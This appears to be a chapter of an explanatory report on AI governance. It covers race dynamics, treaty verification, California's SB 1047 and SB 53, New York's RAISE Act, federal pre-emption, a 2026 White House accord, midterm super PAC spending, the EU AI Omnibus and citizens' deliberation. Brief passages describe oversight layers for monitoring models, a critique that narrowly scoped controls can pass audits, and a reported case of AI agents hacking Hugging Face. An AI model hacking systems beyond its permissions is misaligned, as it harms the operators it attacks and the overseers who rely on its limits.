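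A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, describes competition in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would race even if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down. It is hard to know whether this is true of real companies, because some might slow down if they were certain that the others had. Both kinds of company would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, so the chief executives who called for pacing in September could have been running either kind. A company that fears an accident in its own laboratory might slow down with its rivals, while one that sees a chance to win the market might keep racing. Companies may differ in this respect, and one that would rather race alone could spoil an agreement among seven that would rather slow down together.

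The model probably exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because in it a single racer is enough to ruin the agreement. If an agreement among eight companies could survive one exception, and each of a company's seven rivals is 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that at least six do so is about 85 percent, well above the 50 percent the company needs. A small company that races with old chips may do little damage, though Amodei would reply that one careless company near the frontier could do a great deal of damage.

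Companies also do not decide independently. They hear the same news, hire from the same pool of researchers and may be subject to the same laws. A law that binds all eight could make them slow down together, so the number of rivals would matter much less. But shared influences can also make them all race, for example after a rumour that one has broken its promise.

### Bluffing and cheating

The parties in the first example knew one another's ideals, but in real talks each has a reason to misstate its own. If the party whose ideal is 3 claims that it is 2.5, it appears to accept only values between 2 and 3, and the others might offer it exactly 3. If it claims an ideal of 2 or less, however, it appears to reject every increase, and the others may give up. A single party can bluff carefully, but when ten parties bluff, it is more likely that at least one goes too far, and talks may fail even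 though everyone would have accepted a deal.

Each party also has to believe the others will keep their word. Satellites can help monitor some nuclear treaties, but CeSIA points out that checking an AI agreement could require access to source code, training data and test systems. If a treaty banned AI that can launch cyberattacks on its own, each government would have to show inspectors some of its most valuable secrets or leave the others to suspect it of cheating.

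False accusations also become more common as the number of parties grows. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse each honest country in one year out of 20. A treaty between two countries would produce at least one false accusation in about one year out of ten, and a treaty between 20 countries would do so in about two years out of three. If a single accusation allows everyone to leave, the larger treaty probably will not last long. It would need a way to investigate accusations before anyone acts on them.

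A promise is easier to believe when the parties expect to deal with one another again. West Germany and Japan irrevocably carried out their parts of the Bonn agreement more than six months before President Carter acted on his promise about oil prices. He could have taken the benefits and done nothing, but Putnam notes that hardly anyone in his administration dismissed the promise, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage.

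In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommend starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents for later cooperation. Governments that exchange reports of minor AI incidents will learn whether the others tell the truth before they have to rely on each other in an emergency. This may not work as well if one side expects to gain a permanent lead from advanced AI. That side might keep small promises for years, then break an important one once it no longer needed the others' trust.

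### Negotiating at home and abroad

A government may be unable to keep a promise it intends to keep. Putnam describes international talks as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with other leaders at one table, and at the other faces the legislators, officials and interest groups who have to approve the result. A country's win-set is the range of agreements that would win approval at home, and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

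Suppose two countries want companies to wait before they use a new model to develop the next one. The first country's legislature would approve any wait of four to 12 weeks, and the second's any wait of eight to 16. They can agree on anything from eight to 12. Now suppose the first country starts requiring a two-thirds majority, and some of the members whose votes it needs will accept no more than nine weeks. This strengthens its negotiator's position, because the second country must now settle for eight or nine. If the first country instead requires unanimity and one member will accept no more than six weeks, no agreement is possible.

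Negotiators therefore like to complain about their legislatures. While the United States was negotiating the Panama Canal treaties, its secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. The warning was true, since 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. But if both sides limit what they can accept in this way, their win-sets may no longer overlap. In the talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands War, one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

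Opposition at home also leads to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, when a government breaks a promise because it cannot get approval. Prime Minister Satō of Japan, for example, could not keep a promise on textiles he had made to President Nixon. The other side may struggle to tell whether a government could not keep its word or did not want to, and a dishonest government can blame its parliament for its own choice.

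Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archives from the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's model. The simplest version of the model assumes that a negotiator wants only a deal that is acceptable at home. Real leaders have aims of their own, and some can change what their public will accept or ignore it for a while. A president who thinks AI regulation is a mistake might reject a treaty that most senators would approve.

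### Costs for a few, benefits for many

The people with the most at stake often decide what a government can accept, as Mancur Olson's argument about small and large groups predicts. Suppose a licence would cost each of five companies $1 billion and benefit 300 million citizens by $40 each. The benefits would total $12 billion and the costs $5 billion, but a legislator may hear from all five companies and almost none of the citizens.

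Suppose a group of countries could build a shared centre for testing AI models. It would cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $300 million, divided equally among them. With two countries, each receives $150 million, so either would pay for the whole centre if it had to. With ten, each receives only $30 million, so none would pay for it alone. Each may wait for the others to pay, and the centre may never open even though all ten want it.

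Olson's argument is weaker when the benefits are unequal. A country with most of the frontier developers might gain enough from the centre to pay for all of it, and the others could use it for free. If the ten found a way to make everyone pay, they could also share the cost at $10 million each, compared with $50 million each for two. Concentrated interests can also oppose each other. Companies that sell safety testing could gain a lot from a licence requirement, so they would have as much reason to lobby for it as the companies needing a licence would have to lobby against it.

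### When more parties help

New parties can bring the money or issues that make a deal possible. If one country wants a stricter AI law and another wants chips that the first does not make, they have little to trade. A third country that makes chips and wants safer models could satisfy both. It could also refuse, but the first two countries had no deal before it joined.

Divisions inside a country can also help. At Bonn, a faction in each of the main governments already wanted what foreigners were demanding. Some German officials had privately argued for more spending but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry and the central bank. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press them harder on oil. In Putnam's account, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured.

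In an example from Putnam, 45 percent of a country's voters would accept treaty A but prefer no treaty to B. Another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no treaty to A, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each treaty would win 55 percent of the vote against no treaty, so the country could sign either one. If 90 percent would accept only A, the country would be more united, but its negotiator could get only A approved. A foreign government that will agree only to B therefore has a better chance of a deal with the divided country.

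Domestic divisions do not help countries reach agreement when people at home all want the same thing and differ only over how much to risk for it. In arms talks, for example, hardly anyone complains that the other side has given up too many weapons, so hardliners only make an offer harder to accept. A dispute over who gets the most chips might work like this, but one over how to test models could create allies across borders, such as safety researchers in two rival countries.

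A party kept out of the talks may still be able to block the result. Putnam counts as "ratification" any decision, formal or informal, that is needed to carry out an agreement. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, the agreement has failed at home, whether or not the unions were invited to the negotiations. Governments could likewise agree on limits for AI training without consulting chipmakers, cloud companies or their own security services, and then find that they cannot enforce those limits without these groups' cooperation.

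## How do rival interests shape AI laws in the United States and the European Union?

Lawmaking leaves a better record of who wanted what than diplomacy does, because legislatures publish each version of a bill, and companies and campaigners often publish their letters asking for changes. California is the clearest example, because its legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024 and a milder one a year later.

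### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In its later versions it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The bill would have set up a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

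The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group now called Encode AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules on national security risks should come from the federal government. Defenders of open-weight models feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with a model after downloading it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that universities and small companies would then have fewer open models to build on.

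Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for poor precautions before any harm had happened. In August Wiener dropped the new office and the threat of perjury, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a disaster. He also lowered the standard for developers from giving "reasonable assurance" to taking "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

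Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law covering only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. This is almost the opposite of the companies' complaint, since it implies that the bill regulated too little. He may have had other reasons. He also noted in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor has reason to worry about losing them even without pressure from lobbyists.

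### What survived

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, what the state should do instead. In June 2025 they recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to reflect their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after the two lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

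| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety plan; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
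| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for a repeat | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |

The main change was that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own precautions, while SB 1047 would have made it responsible for taking care, whatever its own plan said. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking its published framework or making false statements about risk, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. The maximum fine under SB 53 is also lower, at $1 million. Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing to train could have reached $10 million.

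The final version of SB 53 also dropped outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required every year from 2026 and a draft of SB 53 from 2030. It kept protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster. It added a requirement that large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters more now that companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

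Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement. The final law meets a small part of that request by allowing the state to accept a federal system for reporting incidents in place of its own.

In New York, Hochul's amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the 72-hour deadline and set up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies wanted the New York and California laws to match, which saves money for honest and careless firms alike. But matching also meant that New York made most of the concessions California had made to get its law signed.

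### Who gets to make the rules?

Companies that failed to stop a state law could still ask Congress to override it, which is known as pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Opponents argued that the moratorium would threaten children's safety online, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The Senate removed the moratorium by the 99 to 1 vote described earlier, and an attempt that autumn to put a similar measure in a defence bill also failed.

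President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told agencies to consider withholding some broadband money from states whose laws they judged onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's remained in force. In 2026 the administration asked Congress to pre-empt burdensome state laws and not to create a new AI regulator. The framework containing these requests (White House, 2026) was still a proposal in July.

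The best argument for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is that a model released in one state is available in all of them, so the strictest state could effectively regulate the whole country. A small company may also struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace the state laws. Much of the disagreement would disappear if Congress passed a strong federal law first. The moratorium proposed in 2025 included no such law, which helps explain why child-safety groups, unions and Republican governors united against it.

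In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise, "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in cyber, chemical and biological defence that no private company can match. That is a good reason for federal testing, but it does not show that states should be forbidden to add their own rules. If the federal law also barred stricter state rules, the concessions in SB 53 would become hard to reverse anywhere in the country.

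In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of a Great American AI Act. Congress still had not passed a general pre-emption law by the November elections.

### A voluntary accord and a proposed ban

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Microsoft, whose chief executive had welcomed pacing earlier that month, is not among them.

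Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to stop them hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
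3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

These are useful steps, but the accord creates no new legal requirement and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. A company could therefore write narrow controls and pass every audit of them.

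The companies could sign the accord for different reasons, so their signatures do not show that they had settled their argument about pacing. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang could sign because the accord left each company to manage its own safety, as they had already wanted. For Dario Amodei, the accord was acceptable because it might lead to something stronger, and its text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

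The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Eleven days earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued several of them, alleging that they had conspired to slow down. The president's approval does not exempt the signatories from antitrust law.

At the other extreme, the Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Even some supporters of strong regulation, such as Gary Marcus, oppose this. Casar has since begun to stress a narrower demand, telling Reason in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. This smaller step would be easier to combine with Amodei's proposed speed limit, but AI already does much of the work of building new models, so the drafters would have to decide how much of that work to allow.

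### The money in the midterms

Both sides of the argument about state laws also used super PACs to try to influence which legislators were elected to settle it. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. In July, Stan (2026) described its aims in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the group $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

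Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave the group $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the nonprofit spend none of it on elections. Anthropic's gift may still help fund campaigns indirectly, because paying for the nonprofit's other work can free the rest of its money for them.

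According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Over two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, was spent for or against Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Stan gives a slightly higher total, reporting that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

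AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million of this in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards. Among competitive general election races, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Estimates of AI groups' spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day.

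Public First's results were mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First's network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost his seat. But it also reports that the network spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in November.

### Why the advertisements talk about something else

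AI companies' investors were paying for Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores, though voters who saw them might not have guessed it. Several of the ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software helps the immigration agency find people to deport. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, is a donor to Leading the Future.

Attacking Bores over deportations rather than AI makes sense if the advertisements were aimed at voters and the spending at other politicians. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so attacking him for regulating it would probably have helped him. Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were much more likely to be angry about deportations. Other politicians knew who was paying for the advertisements and why, and could infer that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too.

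One exception was in Kansas, where a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, bought an advertisement that praised AI but warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The candidate the group supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. Opponents of the industry found AI an easier subject, as Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests.

### What can the results show?

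A super PAC's win record shows little about whether its money changed votes. Super PACs choose their candidates, and one that backs favourites will have a good record even if its advertisements have no effect. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI super PACs modelled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive races.

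Losses can mislead in the same way. Candidates supported by crypto or AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the day after the election, and $74.7 million went to the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence of how AI money fared. Many of the losing candidates were also Republicans in a bad year for their party.

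The Bores race is no easier to interpret. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much. But Lasher might have won anyway, since Jerry Nadler, the congressman giving up the seat, had endorsed him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have spent $8 million helping one supporter of regulation defeat another.

The most important effect of the spending might be on the bills legislators write, which election results don't show. A state legislator who hopes to run for Congress could see what happened to Bores and quietly remove the audits from her own bill. Or she could keep them, having noticed that he became nationally known and that the public was on his side. Finding out which reaction was more common would require comparing the bills that similar legislators wrote before and after the spending. In October Sam Altman said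 that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he was presumably judging by the publicity and the polls, which would not show whether legislators had decided against introducing a bill.

### Delay in Brussels

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, so companies there have mostly argued about when and how it should apply. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and education, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders, including leaders of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both these rules and the ones for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

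Four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules, in a package known as the AI Omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in May 2026, with these main changes:

- Rules for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late.
- Rules for AI inside products that already have safety laws, such as lifts and toys, start on 2 August 2028, a year late.
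- Companies whose generative systems were already on the market get until 2 December 2026 to label their output in a form that machines can detect.
- The EU bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children.

The business leaders got about two-thirds of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses and none for general-purpose models. Frontier developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as scheduled. The people who lose most from the Omnibus are therefore those who may face unfair AI decisions. A job applicant rejected by faulty software, for example, must wait until the end of 2027 for protections that would otherwise have applied in 2026.

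Companies wanted more time, and the governments of Germany and France also supported a delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the Commission's agenda, had called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The standards bodies had fallen behind with the technical standards that explain how to comply, and it is reasonable not to fine a hospital supplier for failing to meet a standard that does not exist yet. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, which makes it harder to tell whose request mattered.

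Over 100 civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, objected to the Omnibus and its companion privacy proposals. They argued that the Commission was weakening fundamental rights in the name of simplification. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but opposed some of the details, including a plan to let companies decide that a system was not high-risk without entering it in a public register. Parliament and the member states restored the registration requirement. The objectors did not prevent the delay, but lawmakers limited it by replacing the Commission's flexible start date, which depended on when the standards were ready, with fixed dates.

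### Is this regulatory capture?

Some experts share the suspicion of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy about how industry might shape regulation to serve its own interests. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. Most were more worried about weak or missing rules than about strict ones that keep out competitors.

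The study is a good guide to where companies might influence AI laws. It cannot establish how much influence they have, because it reports what 17 people believed and did not trace how any particular law was made.

Lobbying records show who can afford to lobby but not who is succeeding, since a company may hire lobbyists because it is winning or because it is afraid of losing. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying and employs the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, which is more than the number of members of the European Parliament.

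A specific request followed by a matching change is stronger evidence of influence. In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials and obtained by *Time* magazine, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act does not automatically treat them as high-risk, but it gives their developers separate duties that OpenAI had not asked for. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, which makes OpenAI's own influence harder to isolate. The 2024 amendments to SB 1047 are clearer evidence because Anthropic's letter was public and Wiener acknowledged adopting some of its suggestions, though the bill never became law.

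A change that suits a company may also improve the law, because legislators often cannot tell how a safety test works until a developer explains it. But several changes to SB 53 that favoured the industry, such as removing the audits and cutting the fines, did little to correct technical mistakes. Legislators may have made them to secure Newsom's signature, in which case the companies' opposition would still have worked, though indirectly.

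The influence of groups that want stricter rules should be judged by the same standard as industry's. Safety groups sponsored California's SB 1047 from the start, so they directly helped set the agenda. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that this turned lawmakers' attention towards catastrophic risks and towards licences that could favour the largest developers. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to think. The placements show that the fellows had access to policymakers, as a lobbyist's meeting does, but nobody has shown that they changed a specific clause. Fellows and lobbyists are both useful to offices that have no AI specialist. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which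 supplied neutral advice on such subjects, in 1995.

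## Can ordinary people deliberate about AI and find common ground?

Polls record what people think about AI on the spot, and legislators hear much more from lobbyists and campaigners than from people without an organisation. Several methods instead give ordinary people time and information, and often a chance to talk to one another, before they answer. Universities, governments and AI companies have tried these methods on AI. Participants usually find more common ground than the public debate suggests, but mostly on how companies and governments should use AI. The sponsors have rarely had to act on what participants agreed on.

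### A citizens' assembly, day by day

A citizens' assembly brings together residents chosen by lottery. According to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), members first learn about the issue, then hear from people with different views, and finally deliberate and vote.

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. For example, if graduates made up 60 of 100 volunteers but should fill only 16 of 40 seats, each graduate would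 have a 27 percent chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 60 percent chance.

The assembly then met over two weekends:

1. Members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and talked with two members of the Swiss parliament.
2. They heard from more experts, worked in groups on what mattered most to them, and voted. This left eight clusters of issues.
3. They reduced the eight clusters to five issues and split into five groups, each of which set objectives for one issue.
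4. The groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and edited the wording together on a large screen.

The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by people, and an independent body to audit AI. None would license or limit the training of large models, although 63 percent of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Perhaps members preferred to recommend measures Switzerland could take on its own.

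A common objection is that the sponsor decides what an assembly discusses. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that organisers act as gatekeepers by choosing the experts and the priorities, and that members tend to work on a question somebody else has framed. In Lausanne the members chose their own issues, which partly answers the objection. But the organisers still chose the experts, and one of the members' proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other Swiss universities. The sponsor stood to gain from that proposal, which raises doubt about its influence. Members may have wanted the funding anyway, since 57 percent of questionnaire respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

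The 177 volunteers were only about 2.5 percent of the people invited. Adjusting the odds of selection reduced the share of graduates from 49 percent of the volunteers to 38 percent of the assembly, but it can only correct for differences the organisers measured. People willing to spend two weekends discussing AI may care more about it than their neighbours do, or have more faith in this kind of exercise.

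### What happens to the proposals?

EPFL has no power to carry out the proposals and offers them as a basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked its residents how the county government should use AI, a narrower question that the county could act on. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 29 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in the spring of 2026. They worked for about 40 hours, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, and council members have said they will consider adopting them into law.

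A county can change how its offices use AI but cannot control what OpenAI trains. Organisers of local assemblies therefore often have to choose between a question their sponsor can act on and a more important one.

In late 2024 an Irish citizens' jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation to ensure ethical use (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025)). In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, by contrast, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened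 many of them.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll also begins with a random sample, but it does not ask the participants to agree on anything. They answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without deliberating. Suppose support for requiring a licence to train large models rises from 50 to 60 percent among participants and from 50 to 54 percent in the control group. Deliberation then probably accounts for about six of the ten points, and something else, such as the news, for the other four.

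Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin, has run several of these on AI, including two large ones for Meta. The first had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a control group of 1,108 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The second had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

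In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to using agents for these tasks too, if the agent protected their privacy or left them in control, for example by asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of making assumptions.

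It is hard to find anything the companies did differently as a result. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration but does not name a product or policy that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. That may be true, but the questions also left little room for an unwelcome answer, because asking how people should use agents and where they see the most value assumes that companies will go on building them.

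Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. With a sample of 52, chance alone could put a result out by about 14 percentage points. Meanwhile, a working group appointed by the governor agreed unanimously on how to rework the law, The Durango Herald reported. Its proposal became the basis of a new bill, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), and the state replaced the old law in May 2026. The working group had the governor's backing, whereas Stanford had organised the poll itself, and even good deliberation has little influence on a law unless someone with power has agreed to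 listen.

Taiwan's government consulted the public about a problem it was ready to legislate on. In March 2024, its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people, and about 450 of those who volunteered met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers. The fraud was already a national scandal, so Taiwan might have passed a similar law anyway.

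### Does deliberation change minds?

Deliberation can change people's views a lot. In a 2019 deliberative poll on American politics, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 percent.

Deliberation seems to make people more favourable towards AI. The members in Lausanne reported a more positive view of AI by the end, and the change was statistically significant, but the evidence was self-reports from 39 members, with no control group. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues provide better evidence from a deliberative poll, with a control group, on the use of AI in public decisions such as who should get parole. Participants became more supportive after learning about specific uses, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab.

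An opponent of AI may suspect that organisers who work on AI persuaded people to view it more favourably, while a supporter may say that people fear what they do not understand. The control group shows that the event caused the change, but not which explanation is right. We can also learn little from the results about how a discussion of frontier AI would go. Learning how a parole algorithm works may reassure people, but they could easily become more worried after learning how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

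### Finding statements that unite groups

Assemblies are expensive and small. Polis, a free online tool, lets thousands of people take part without meeting. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They cannot reply to a statement, so they have little reason to provoke one another. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that have support in every group.

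To rank the statements, Polis calculates a score for each group and multiplies the scores together:

(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from counting too much. A statement that only one person had seen and liked would score 1 without them, but scores 2/3 with them. A statement nobody has voted on scores 1/2.

Suppose the software finds one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on three invented statements.

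| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody should train a large model without a licence" | 76 | 4 | 80 | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| "Companies should report serious AI incidents to the government" | 52 | 14 | 66 | 53/82 × 15/22 = 0.44 |
| "AI should benefit people" | 78 | 19 | 97 | 79/82 × 20/22 = 0.88 |

The licence has more total support than incident reporting but scores less than half as high, because most of the smaller group rejects it. A simple majority vote would have hidden that opposition. Politicians who want a rule that will survive a change of government have good reason to start with incident reporting.

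The third statement wins easily but would not help anyone draft a law. This illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that rewarding agreement across groups also rewards vagueness, much as consensus did in the UN's talks in Geneva. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for specific proposals and removing slogans, though this gives them some power over the result. They could also publish several statements instead of one winner. Sara Fish and colleagues (2023) developed a method that uses a language model to write a short list of statements, aiming to include one that represents each sufficiently large group.

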